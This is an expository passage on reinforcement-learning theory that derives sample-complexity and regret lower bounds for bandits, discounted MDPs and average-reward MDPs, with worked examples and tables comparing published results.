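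The saving applies to the average number of pulls but not to the maximum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that an agent with a fixed limit on its pulls needs order (K/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls even with the promise. In this family, any history that can occur in the reference can also occur in an alternative, so a limit that always holds in the alternatives also holds in the reference. The limit must therefore be at least the average computed above, which is 1,165 pulls in the example.

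### From pulls to regret

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use the same family to prove a lower bound on regret over T rounds. They study bandits in which an adversary may fix any sequence of rewards in advance, but their lower bound uses only coin-flip rewards, so it also holds for ordinary bandits.

In the alternative for arm k, each round spent on another arm adds ε to the regret, so the expected regret is ε(T − E_k[N_k]), where E_k is the expectation in that alternative. To prove that the regret is large, we must show that the agent cannot pull arm k much more often than it would in the reference.

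N_k lies between 0 and T, so its averages in two environments differ by at most T times the total variation distance between the histories. Pinsker's inequality and the KL equality bound that distance, which gives

E_k[N_k] ≤ E₀[N_k] + (T/2) √(E₀[N_k] log(1/(1 − 4ε²))).

This inequality is not enough for any particular k, since the agent may favour that arm from the start. Auer and colleagues therefore average over the alternatives, as if someone had drawn the good arm at random before the first round. The terms E₀[N_k] sum to T, so their average is T/K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots √E₀[N_k] sum to at most √(KT), with equality when the agent divides its pulls evenly in the reference. The average regret over the K alternatives is therefore at least

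εT × (1 − 1/K − ½ √((T/K) log(1/(1 − 4ε²)))).

For small ε this is close to εT(1 − 1/K − ε√(T/K)). The factor εT is the loss of an agent that never pulls the good arm. The term 1/K is the share of rounds in which an agent without information picks the good arm, and the last term bounds how much learning can increase that share. Some alternative has at least the average regret, so the bound holds for the worst case.

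Other proofs reach the same rate. Chi starts from a reference environment with one slightly better arm, finds the arm that the agent pulls least there, and builds a single alternative in which that arm is the best. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, this gives a regret of at least √((K − 1)T)/27 in one of the two environments. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* treats the arm chosen in each round as a guess at the best arm. If T is below a small constant times K/ε², the guess is wrong with probability at least 1/12 in every round, and the losses add up to order εT. This proof needs only the divergence of independent coin flips, but its constants multiply to roughly 1/940.

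### Fitting the difference to the number of rounds

The prover still has to choose ε. The simplified formula is largest at ε = ½(1 − 1/K)√(K/T), where the regret is about ¼(1 − 1/K)²√(KT). Auer and colleagues set ε = ¼√(K/T), which is the same choice when K = 2, and obtain

regret ≥ √(KT)/20

for every K ≥ 2 and T ≥ K. With fewer rounds than arms, the agent cannot even try every arm once, and their bound is T/20.

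With K = 10 and T = 100,000, √(K/T) = 0.01 and √(KT) = 1,000. The best choice of ε is 0.0045, so the good arm succeeds with probability 0.5045. An agent that divides its rounds evenly pulls each arm 10,000 times. The share of successes on one arm then has a standard deviation of 0.005 from chance, which is larger than the advantage the agent is trying to detect. The table evaluates the full formula at several values of ε.

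| ε | Divergence after 10,000 pulls of the good arm | Regret of an agent that learns nothing | Lower bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.0025 | 0.125 | 225 | 162 |
| 0.0045 | 0.41 | 405 | 202 |
| 0.009 | 1.62 | 810 | none |
| 0.02 | 8.0 | 1,800 | none |

With ε = 0.001 the agent learns almost nothing, but choosing arms at random gives a regret of only 90, so no proof could show a larger regret for this family. With ε = 0.02 each mistake adds much more regret, but the agent has enough rounds to find the good arm and stop making mistakes.

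The last two rows have no bounds because Pinsker's inequality is too weak there to rule out an agent that always pulls the good arm. Such an agent is still impossible, so regret is not zero. Finding the good arm takes about 1/ε² pulls of each arm, and each pull of a worse arm loses ε, for a total loss of about K/ε. This loss falls as ε grows, whereas the largest possible loss, εT, rises. The two are equal at √(KT) when ε = √(K/T). This value of ε is the hardest difference for the agent, and it shrinks as the number of rounds T grows.

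Because ε depends on T, the hard environment for 100,000 rounds is not the hard environment for 10 million. If ε stays at 0.0045, a good agent eventually identifies the better arm, and from then on its regret grows only like log T, the rate that Lai and Robbins established in 1985 for a bandit that does not change with T. Auer and colleagues explain that this result does not conflict with their own bound, in which the prover chooses the bandit after T, so each T has its own worst case.

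For the same K and T, the paper's own algorithm, Exp3, guarantees regret of at most 2.63√(KT log K), or about 3,990. In 2002, the √(log K) factor was still an open gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* credits Audibert and Bubeck (2010) with an upper bound of order √(KT), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2016) accordingly gives √(KT) as the exact rate for the adversarial problem.

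Researchers still use pairs of bandits that differ in one arm. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026), the agent can also ask which action is best, up to k times. The answers carry information too, so the proof must add their divergence to that of the pulls. The queries contribute at most 1/20 to a total divergence of at most 5/4. The resulting lower bound is of order min(KT/k, √(K(T − k))). With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, KT/k becomes the smaller term once k reaches about 1,000.

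## States that repeat themselves: where the cube of the discount horizon comes from

When one transition determines the rewards of many later steps, a small uncertainty about its probability can become a large uncertainty about value. In discounted MDPs, this makes the lower bound grow with the cube of the discount horizon, which can be shown with environments of only two to four states.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

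In a discounted MDP, a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value of a policy is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but the weight at the horizon has fallen to about 0.35 for γ = 0.9 and 0.37 for γ = 0.99.

Discounting can also represent a chance of stopping. If the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted value.

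### Many bandits side by side

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) obtained an early lower bound for discounted MDPs by placing many bandits side by side, one in each state. In the simplest version, each of S states has A arms, every pull returns the agent to the same state, and a generative model supplies the samples. As in the bandit construction, each alternative environment makes a single arm better than the rest by b, so the agent has to check all SA arms.

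The horizon affects the number of samples through b. An agent that always pulls the better arm gains b per step, which adds up to b/(1 − γ) in value. A value gap of 2ε therefore requires b = 2ε(1 − γ). The number of samples per arm is of order 1/b², which is 1/((1 − γ)²ε²). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, comparing yes-or-no answers gives 3,310 samples per arm for γ = 0.9 and about 331,000 for γ = 0.99.

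So this arrangement gives the factor SA but only the square of the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, add that Strehl and colleagues' bound held only for a specific class of policies. A bound that grows faster with the horizon requires an environment in which a single random event affects many rewards.

### A state that repeats itself

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) found such an environment. Chen and colleagues present its core with two states and one action. The first state pays 1 per step. After each step it repeats with probability p, and otherwise the agent moves to the second state, which pays nothing and which the agent never leaves. With only one action there is nothing to choose, so the task is to estimate the value V of the first state. It satisfies V = 1 + γpV, and therefore

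V = 1/(1 − γp).

In the reference environment, the state repeats with probability p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). Then 1 − γp = 4(1 − γ)/3, so V = 3/(4(1 − γ)), which is three quarters of the largest possible value. In the alternative environment, the state repeats with a slightly higher probability, p + α.

1. **The change in p.** Raising p by α raises V by about γα/(1 − γp)², or 9γα/(16(1 − γ)²). To shift the value by ε, α must therefore be about 16(1 − γ)²ε/(9γ), which is of order ε(1 − γ)². Chen and colleagues use α = 32(1 − γ)²ε/(9γ²), slightly more than twice as much. The two values are then more than 2ε apart, and no estimate is within ε of both.
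2. **The variance.** Each sample shows only whether the state repeated, so it is a coin flip with variance p(1 − p). Since 1 − p = (1 − γ)/(3γ), the variance is of order 1 − γ.
3. **The divergence.** The KL divergence per sample is about α²/(2p(1 − p)). This is of order ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(1 − γ) = ε²(1 − γ)³, and for γ near 1 it is close to 19(1 − γ)³ε².

The agent therefore needs on the order of log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. The table gives exact divergences for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, again comparing yes-or-no answers.

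| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 | 100 |
| Probability p of repeating | 0.963 | 0.9966 |
| Value in the reference | 7.5 | 75 |
| Change α in the probability | 0.0044 | 0.000036 |
| Variance p(1 − p) | 0.036 | 0.0034 |
| Divergence per sample | 0.00029 | 0.0000002 |
| Samples needed per state-action | 9,055 | 13.4 million |

Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the number of samples required by about 1,480. The cube accounts for a factor of 1,000, and most of the rest comes from powers of γ that approach 1 as the horizon grows. For the side-by-side bandits, the same change multiplies the number of samples by only 100.

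Chen and colleagues state their result with a cruder constant. With at most 0.003/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, every estimator is off by more than ε with probability above 0.1 in at least one of the two environments. For ε = 0.1, this limit is 300 samples at γ = 0.9 and 300,000 at γ = 0.99.

Part of the cube comes from measuring error in absolute terms. An error tolerance of 0.1 is much stricter when values can reach 100 than when they can reach 10. If ε is instead a fixed fraction c of the largest possible value, so that ε = c/(1 − γ), the requirement is of order 1/((1 − γ)c²), which is linear in the horizon.

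### Why the probability is just below 1

Lattimore and Hutter get the same power for the number of samples sufficient in a similar two-state example. Estimating the value within ε requires estimating p within about ε(1 − γ)². Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the coin's variance, gives a sample size of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Bernstein's inequality multiplies this by the variance, p(1 − p). In their example p is above γ, so the variance is below 1 − γ and cancels one of the four factors of 1/(1 − γ), leaving the cube.

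A different p could give a larger lower bound, so the table repeats the calculation for γ = 0.99 with several probabilities. For each one, α is chosen so that the values are slightly more than 2ε apart.

| Probability of repeating | Value in the reference | Change in the probability | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.052 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.0024 | 80,000 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.000081 | 8.0 million |
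| 0.9966 | 75 | 0.000036 | 13.4 million |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 0.000021 | 1.1 million |

When p is ½, the agent leaves the rewarding state almost at once, so the horizon hardly matters. When p is 0.9999, the agent usually stays there much longer than the horizon, so the value is near its maximum. The agent rarely sees a departure in the reference, but departures are about a fifth rarer in the alternative, and this relative difference is large enough to detect with fewer samples.

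To leading order, the number of samples is proportional to p(1 − p)/(1 − γp)⁴. If we treat the first factor p as 1, which is accurate for long horizons, the maximum is at exactly p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). Azar and colleagues chose this value, so their choice is the hardest one for a state of this kind.

### From one state to S states and A actions

Chen and colleagues turn the estimation problem into a choice of policy by using S − 1 rewarding states with A actions each, and one absorbing state without reward. In the reference environment, the first action in every rewarding state keeps the agent there with probability p + α, and every other action does so with probability p. Each alternative environment changes one rewarding state by swapping the first action's probability with that of another action. This gives 1 + (S − 1)(A − 1) environments, each with a different best policy.

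An alternative differs from the reference at two state-actions, so both contribute to the divergence. Chen and colleagues then apply Fano's inequality, which bounds the error of a test among many possibilities. They assume N samples of every state-action. If

N ≤ log(SA/4) / (4096(1 − γ)³ε²),

then for any method there is an environment in which it returns a policy that is not within ε of the best with probability at least ¼. The total requirement is therefore of order SA log(SA)/((1 − γ)³ε²).

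The loss in this construction comes from repeating a mistake. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent that takes the worse action once and the better one afterwards loses only 0.03, while a policy that takes the worse action every time the state repeats loses 0.23, more than 2ε. Chen and colleagues present the value of repeating the mistake as the value of making it once and then acting optimally. This is a slip, but the lower bound still holds because the policies they consider always take the same action in the same state.

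### An agent that has to travel

An agent with a generative model can simulate any trajectory through the environment, so a lower bound for such agents also holds for agents that must travel from state to state. The reverse is not true, because having to travel can slow learning even when the problem would be easy with direct sampling. Lattimore and Hutter use this fact and prove their bound for every history-dependent policy.

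These lower bounds apply to the number of time steps at which an agent's current policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state, rather than the number of samples it needs before it returns a policy.

Their environment has four states:

- **A waiting state** pays nothing. It repeats with probability 1/(2 − γ), whatever the agent does, and then leads to the choice state.
- **A choice state** offers A actions. Each leads to the good state with probability ½, except for one action with probability ½ + 16ε(1 − γ). Otherwise the agent enters the bad state.
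- **A good state** pays 1 per step and repeats with probability 2 − 1/γ before leading back to the waiting state.
- **A bad state** works in the same way but pays nothing.

Reaching the good state instead of the bad one is worth 1/(2(1 − γ)), so a wrong choice lowers the value by about 8ε. For γ = 0.99, the average round trip takes 201 steps: 101 waiting, one in the choice state and 99 in the good or bad state. With ε = 0.1, the better action reaches the good state with probability 0.516, and distinguishing this from ½ at δ = 0.05 takes about 5,200 samples. An agent with a generative model can request these samples directly, but one that has to travel gets a sample every 201 steps on average, so it needs about a million steps for a single action.

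The coin in the choice state is nearly fair, so its variance is close to ¼ and the number of informative samples grows only with the square of the horizon. The third factor of the horizon comes from the waiting state. No action there is a mistake, but an agent that will choose badly when the wait ends already has a policy with a lower value. Discounting over the wait halves this loss in value, to about 4ε, so each bad choice can leave the policy more than ε below optimal for a whole wait of about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

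An agent might change its plans while it waits, which makes the proof more difficult.

1. Take any agent and run it in this environment, using pulls of an unknown bandit to decide between the good state and the bad one. This turns the agent into a bandit algorithm.
2. At the start of each wait, work out which action the agent would take after each possible length of the wait, and record the action with the greatest discounted weight. After 2N waits, name the action recorded most often.
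3. If N is of order A log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)²ε²), the bandit bound of Mannor and Tsitsiklis implies that this answer is wrong with probability at least δ. In that case, the agent's plans gave at least half of their weight to worse actions in at least N of the waits.
4. With high probability, at least two thirds of all waits last 1/(4(1 − γ)) steps or more. The weight on worse actions cannot fall quickly, so in such a wait the policy remains more than ε below the best for at least 1/(16(1 − γ)) steps.

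Multiplying the number of bad waits by their length gives on the order of A log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) bad time steps. Lattimore and Hutter obtain the factor S by chaining copies of the environment together, but do not work out the details. They present the result as a refinement of Strehl and colleagues' approach, with the waiting state as the main addition.

### The same template with a fixed horizon

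Certainty equivalence is a simple method that estimates every transition probability by its observed frequency and then computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. To find out whether this method wastes samples, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues adapt the self-loop to undiscounted episodes of H steps.

In their environments, the agent first chooses an action, and each action leads with certainty to its own rewarding state. That state has only one action, so a single wrong choice loses the whole difference in value. H takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). The state repeats with probability 1 − 1/H, which gives a variance of order 1/H, and the same three steps lead to the factor H³/ε² in their lower bound.

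Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that the bound of Azar and colleagues applied only to algorithms that make independent predictions for independent state-actions. Their own likelihood-ratio proof covers any algorithm because it compares one reference environment with a separate alternative for each rewarding state.

In *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, Barua and Khodadadian (2026) study a method that adjusts a policy directly, without building a model of the environment. They also prove a lower bound of order SAH⁴/ε² for any algorithm with a generative model. Their environments reverse the self-loop, so that the agent starts among states that give no reward, and each action has a chance of at most 1/(2H) of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every remaining step. The best action is slightly more likely than the others to lead there.

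If the chances differ by α, an agent that always chooses badly loses up to about αH at each of H steps, so α must be of order ε/H². A chance of order 1/H has a variance of the same order, which again gives H³/ε² samples. The fourth power of H appears because the transition probabilities may change from step to step, so the agent must check SAH combinations of state, action and step instead of SA pairs of state and action.

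Many practical policies have continuous parameters instead of a separate entry for each state. Researchers often prove that policy-gradient methods work by assuming gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy with a small gradient performs nearly as well as the best one. This assumption excludes many environments, and the hard ones might have been among them. In *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026) adapt the construction of Azar and colleagues to policies with continuous parameters. They prove that, even under gradient domination, any algorithm needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) trajectories when rewards are at most 1 in absolute value. A trajectory lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the expected number of interactions again grows with the cube of the horizon.

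### Where upper and lower bounds agree

For discounted MDPs with a generative model, the number of samples needed is known up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove that on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough for a method that estimates the MDP and plans in the estimate, over the whole range of ε.

Covering that range took several years. According to Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues, Azar and colleagues' matching upper bound required ε to be below 1/√((1 − γ)S), and Sidford and colleagues (2018) required ε to be at most 1. Agarwal and colleagues (2020) extended the range to √(1/(1 − γ)), and Li and colleagues (2023) covered all of it by adding random perturbations. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the four limits on ε are 1, 1, 10 and 100.

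The other results leave more open, as the table shows. Its bounds omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Lower bound | Where an upper bound matches |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, generative model (Chen and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | For all ε |
| Discounted, agent travels (Lattimore and Hutter) | SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) bad time steps | If each state-action has at most two possible next states |
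| H steps, certainty equivalence (Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues) | SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε² samples | As δ approaches 0 |
| H steps, transitions change with the step (Barua and Khodadadian) | SAH⁴/ε² samples | For natural policy gradient, with the loss averaged over runs |
| Discounted, policies with continuous parameters (Cesani and colleagues) | 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) trajectories | In the power of ε, but not of the horizon |

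The condition in the third row requires a very small δ. The upper bound of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/δ) + SH log A, ignoring constants. With 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps, the added term is 693, whereas log(1/δ) is 3 for δ = 0.05. For log(1/δ) to exceed the added term, δ must be below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

For policy-gradient methods with discounting, the best upper bounds that Barua and Khodadadian list grow with the fifth power of the horizon, while the lower bound grows with the cube. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100, so the two extra powers are a factor of 10,000. Barua and Khodadadian name extending their own guarantees to infinite horizons as a next step.

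## Two states and a slow way back: the construction for agents that are never reset

Resets and discounting both limit how much reward an agent can lose from a bad step. Many continuing tasks, such as managing a queue or a warehouse, have neither. Lower bounds for such tasks replace the horizon with the time an agent needs to get back from a bad part of the environment.

### Average reward and diameter

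The average reward of a policy is its total reward over T steps divided by T, in the limit of large T. Regret after T steps is T times the best average reward, minus the reward the agent collected.

If some mistakes are irreversible, no algorithm can guarantee small regret. When an agent enters a region without reward and cannot leave, its regret grows by the best average reward on every later step, and it cannot know beforehand which action to avoid. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how reversible mistakes are by the diameter D. Each ordered pair of states has a shortest expected travel time from the first to the second, achieved by the fastest policy for that pair. D is the longest of these times.

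### The two-state environment

State 0 gives no reward and state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. In state 1, every action leads back to state 0 with probability δ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Here δ is a transition probability, not a chance of failure. In state 0 of the reference environment, every action leads to state 1 with probability δ. Each alternative environment raises this probability to δ + ε for one good action. In the reference environment, moving from either state to the other takes 1/δ steps on average, so the diameter is 1/δ.

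Let p be the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1, and x the long-run share of time in state 1. Moves in the two directions must balance, so xδ = (1 − x)p, and

x = p/(p + δ).

The share is ½ with an ordinary action and (δ + ε)/(2δ + ε) with the good one. An agent that never uses the good action therefore loses ε/(4δ + 2ε) per step, which is close to ε/(4δ) when ε is small. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the shares are 0.5 and 0.524, so the agent loses about 0.024 per step because of a difference of 0.001 in one probability.

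Only the good action in state 0 is informative. Jaksch and colleagues show that each time the agent takes it, the KL divergence grows by at most ε²/δ. For small δ and ε the exact value is about half of that, and in the example it is 0.000047. A bandit arm with the same advantage of 0.024 over a fair coin would add 0.0011 per pull, about 24 times as much. In general the ratio is about 1/(4δ), a quarter of the diameter. The agent learns less per visit here because it usually stays in state 0, and the good action makes that only slightly less likely.

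### From the loss to the regret

Suppose state 0 has m actions. Jaksch and colleagues adapt the bandit argument of Auer and colleagues, averaging over which action is good.

1. In the reference, the agent spends about T/2 steps in state 0 whatever it does. Averaged over the m actions, it takes each one T/(2m) times.
2. By the KL equality and Pinsker's inequality, the agent takes an action at most T√(E₀[N]ε²/(2δ)) more often when that action is good than in the reference, where E₀[N] is its expected count in the reference. Averaged over the actions, this excess is at most (εT/2)√(T/(mδ)).
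3. Each use of the good action raises the expected total reward by at most ε/δ.
4. An agent that never uses it loses about εT/(4δ). Subtracting the most that the agent can win back leaves, up to terms that do not grow with T,

average regret ≥ (εT/δ) × (¼ − 1/(2m) − (ε/2)√(T/(mδ))).

For large m, the best choice is ε = ¼√(mδ/T), which gives a regret of √(mT/δ)/32. The table uses the best ε for 40 actions and 10 million steps.

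| Diameter 1/δ | Moves to state 1 seen per action | Best ε | Loss per step without the good action | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,500 | 0.00015 | 0.0004 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 0.000048 | 0.0012 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.000015 | 0.0037 | 17,000 |

When the diameter grows a hundredfold, the agent sees a hundredth as many moves between the two states, so the relative error in its estimate of each probability is ten times as large. The average reward depends on the ratio ε/δ, so the loss that can go unnoticed also grows tenfold, which is why the bound contains √D.

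As in the bandit construction, the worst environment depends on T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) instead bounds the regret in one given environment.

### Joining copies by a tree

Jaksch and colleagues build an environment with S states from S/2 copies of the two-state environment, only one of which contains a good action. They reserve roughly half the actions for the test and use the others for moving between copies. These moves always succeed, give no reward and connect the copies' 0 states in a tree. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 50 copies with 4 test actions each, so the agent has 200 state-action pairs to check.

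The tree keeps travel short. If the 50 copies were arranged in a row, the agent might have to take 49 steps, and the diameter would grow in proportion to the number of states. In the tree, the agent can reach any copy from the root in three moves. Jaksch and colleagues set δ = 4/D so that waiting to change state uses only part of the allowed diameter, leaving the rest for travel.

An exact analysis must account for the time the agent spends travelling. Jaksch and colleagues avoid this by merging all the 0 states into one. The merged environment is easier because the agent can switch between copies without travelling, and its best average reward is the same. Any lower bound on regret in the merged environment therefore also holds in the tree. With about SA/4 actions to check, this lower bound is of order √(DSAT).

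Their theorem states that the regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT) when S and A are at least 10, D ≥ 20 log S/log A and T ≥ DSA. The proof supports the √(DSAT) rate, but only with a smaller constant. Its last line bounds the regret below by 0.015√(mT/δ), and since 1/δ = D/4 and m is at most SA/4, this bound is at most about 0.004√(DSAT).

*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) obtains a better constant by keeping the tree and accounting for the steps spent moving through it. The tree is binary, so it needs only three travel actions per state and leaves A − 3 actions for the test. A step towards the good copy adds no regret, but such steps can outnumber steps away from it by at most L, the longest distance in the tree. The paper also uses the exact KL divergence. The constant is 0.02 when S ≥ 40,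 A ≥ 10, D ≥ 8(L + 1) and T ≥ 25DSA, and it approaches 1/32, about 0.031, as all of these grow. With 40 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 64 and 640,000 steps, any agent has a regret of at least 2,560 in some environment.

### Bias, span and one-way diameter

The diameter can exaggerate the difficulty, because an agent may never need to visit the states that are hard to reach. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) uses two smaller quantities. Both are defined using the bias of a state, which is the extra total reward an optimal agent collects by starting there, relative to the best average. The span is the difference between the highest and the lowest bias. The one-way diameter D_ow is the longest expected time needed to reach the state with the highest bias.

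With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most D_ow, because an agent that starts in a bad state can travel to the best one and act optimally from there, losing at most the best average reward for each step of the trip. D_ow is at most D, because it measures travel to only one destination.

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1, one action leads from the first to the second with probability 0.01, and no action leads back. The span is then 10, D_ow is 100 and D is infinite. In the environment of Jaksch and colleagues, by contrast, the span within one copy is 1/(2δ + ε), about half of that copy's diameter.

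### A stronger bound whose proof does not work

Bartlett and Tewari also published a lower bound of order D_ow√(SAT), with a proof sketch. If the bound were correct, no algorithm could achieve regret of order √(D_ow SAT) in every environment. They change the two-state environment so that the agent leaves state 0 with probability α = 1/D_ow, whichever action it takes. In state 1, which gives reward, the agent returns to state 0 with the much smaller probability δ = α², and a good action in state 1 reduces this to δ − ε. The sketch goes as follows, leaving out constants that don't matter here.

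1. To find the good action, the agent has to try each of about SA candidates δ/ε² times.
2. Each step without the good action costs at least ε/(4α).
3. The regret is therefore at least the product, SAδ/(4αε).
4. Setting ε = δ√(SA/T) turns this into √(SAT)/(4α), which is D_ow√(SAT)/4.

The third step fails because the agent may not have time for all these tries. With this ε, the first step requires T/δ tries, which is D_ow² times the length of the run. For D_ow = 100, SA = 100 and 10 million steps, the formula gives a regret of about 790,000, but an agent that stays in the good copy and never takes the good action loses only about 310.

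If we choose ε so that the tries take exactly T steps, the product becomes √(SAδT)/(4α). At δ = α² this is √(SAT)/4, so the bound no longer depends on the diameter.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, worked through the argument with the full bandit proof instead of a count of tries. Their bound for two states is proportional to

√(D_ow/(1 + 1/(δD_ow))) × √(AT),

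where δ is the probability of falling back from state 1. Whatever δ is, the first factor never exceeds √D_ow. It is of that order when the two states are about equally hard to leave, as in the environment of Jaksch and colleagues. With S/2 copies, this proves a bound of order √(D_ow SAT). Osband and Van Roy concluded that the stronger bound was only a conjecture, and probably false.

They suspected that the sketch counted regret twice. A wrong action in state 1 can reduce value by up to about D_ow, because it may send the agent to state 0 for D_ow steps without reward. A proof can count this regret either as the expected loss in value when the agent chooses the action, or as the missing reward at each step. If it counts the loss in value, it must not also count the missing reward during the wait in state 0.

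In the original two-state environment with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, each ordinary action in state 0 reduces value by ε/(2δ + ε), or 0.048. An agent that uses only ordinary actions is in state 0 half the time, so it loses 0.024 per step on average, which matches the difference between the two long-run shares. Counting a loss of 0.048 on every step would double the result, and the overestimate grows when the state with the decision is rarer.

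The mistake was easy to miss. Jaksch and colleagues had noted in 2010 that D is the square of D_ow in Bartlett and Tewari's example, so the stronger bound agreed there with their own bound of √(DSAT). But √(DSAT) applies to the worst case over all environments of diameter D, and this environment isn't one of the worst.

### How far upper bounds match

The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, has regret of order DS√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor. This exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √(DS), which is about 51 for 40 states and a diameter of 64. Later work closed the gap and replaced the diameter with the span. The lower bound also holds with the span in place of the diameter, because the two are proportional in the hard environment. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (2024) uses the same proportionality to obtain a lower bound of order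 d√(span × T) for environments whose transition probabilities depend on d unknown parameters.

Zhang and Ji (2019) were the first to reach regret of order √(span × SAT), up to logarithms, according to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026). Their algorithm requires prior knowledge of the span and is computationally impractical. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) removed both restrictions with a polynomial-time algorithm.

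These results also disprove the stronger lower bound of D_ow√(SAT). The span is at most D_ow, so an algorithm with regret of order √(span × SAT) has regret below this bound once D_ow and T are large enough. Osband and Van Roy's conjecture that √(DSAT) is achievable is therefore correct for large T.

Zamir and colleagues calculate that the 2024 algorithm is guaranteed to reach the optimal rate only when T exceeds span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which is about 10⁶⁴ steps for a span of 10, 10 states and 5 actions. Their own algorithm needs on the order of span × S³A steps (50,000 in this example) if the span is known in advance, and span² × S³A (500,000) if it is not. They prove that part of the difference between these two cases is unavoidable. Without prior knowledge of the span, every algorithm has an additional regret term of at least order span² × SA, while their algorithm for a known span has one of order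 span × S²A.

An agent cannot rely on measuring the span first. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on the span, even with a generative model and only three states and two actions. The hard environment has a span of ½. If one reward R rises slightly above ½, a different policy becomes optimal and the span jumps to (1 + p)R/p, where p is a small transition probability. For p = 0.001, the new span is about 500.

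*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a similar pair of environments. In the first, the agent can reach a good state with a tiny probability ε, the best average reward is 1, and the span and the diameter are both 1/ε. In the second, ε is 0, the best average reward and the span are both ½, but the diameter is infinite because the good state is unreachable. An agent that has not yet seen the rare transition cannot tell whether to keep looking for it.

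### A two-point proof from August 2026

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) applies the two-point method to agents that must plan for a change in their environment. The agent draws N samples of every state-action pair from a generative model. Its policy's score is the average reward in the worst environment that can result from moving the transition distribution at each state-action pair by at most σ in total variation distance.

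The two environments in their proof share a decision state, where actions 2 and 3 each have a small chance of leading to their own rewarding state. One action has a slightly higher chance, and the environments differ only in which action that is. This is close to the two-state construction, except that the second environment has a different good action instead of an additional one.

The first case has no change, a span limit of 100 and a tolerated loss of 0.01. The better action succeeds with probability 0.024 and the other with probability 0.02. Both rewarding states give a reward of 1 per step, and the agent leaves them with probability 0.02.

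1. **From policy to test.** The average rewards of the two actions are 0.545 and 0.5. Yang and colleagues show that a policy which picks the better action at most half the time loses more than 0.01. A good policy therefore reveals the environment, and the test names whichever of the two actions the policy picks more often.
2. **From test to divergence.** By Le Cam's method and Pinsker's inequality, if the total KL divergence is at most ¼, every test errs with probability above ¼ in one of the environments.
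3. **From divergence to samples.** Sampling both actions once adds 0.00075 to the divergence. With up to 335 samples of each, every algorithm can therefore fail with probability above ¼.

In general, this gives N of order span/ε², where ε is the tolerated loss.

Robustness makes the same decision harder to learn. Suppose σ = 0.1, and let the success probabilities in the sampled environment be 0.124 and 0.12. The worst change moves 0.1 of probability from each to a state with no reward, which leaves 0.024 and 0.02 again. The value of choosing correctly is almost the same as before, but the samples have a larger variance. Each pair of samples now adds only 0.00015, and the limit rises to 1,673.

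This effect produces an extra term in the lower bound. Write H₀ for the span in the sampled environment and H_σ for the corresponding span under the worst change. The sample complexity is of order

(SA/ε²) × (min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²),

and the second term drops out when ε is larger than about σH₀. In that case, a suitable optimal policy for the sampled environment is already good enough, because the change can lower its average reward by at most σH₀. Yang and colleagues also give algorithms that match the bound up to logarithmic factors, whether or not they know the spans. Earlier guarantees grew with the square of a span even when σ was small.

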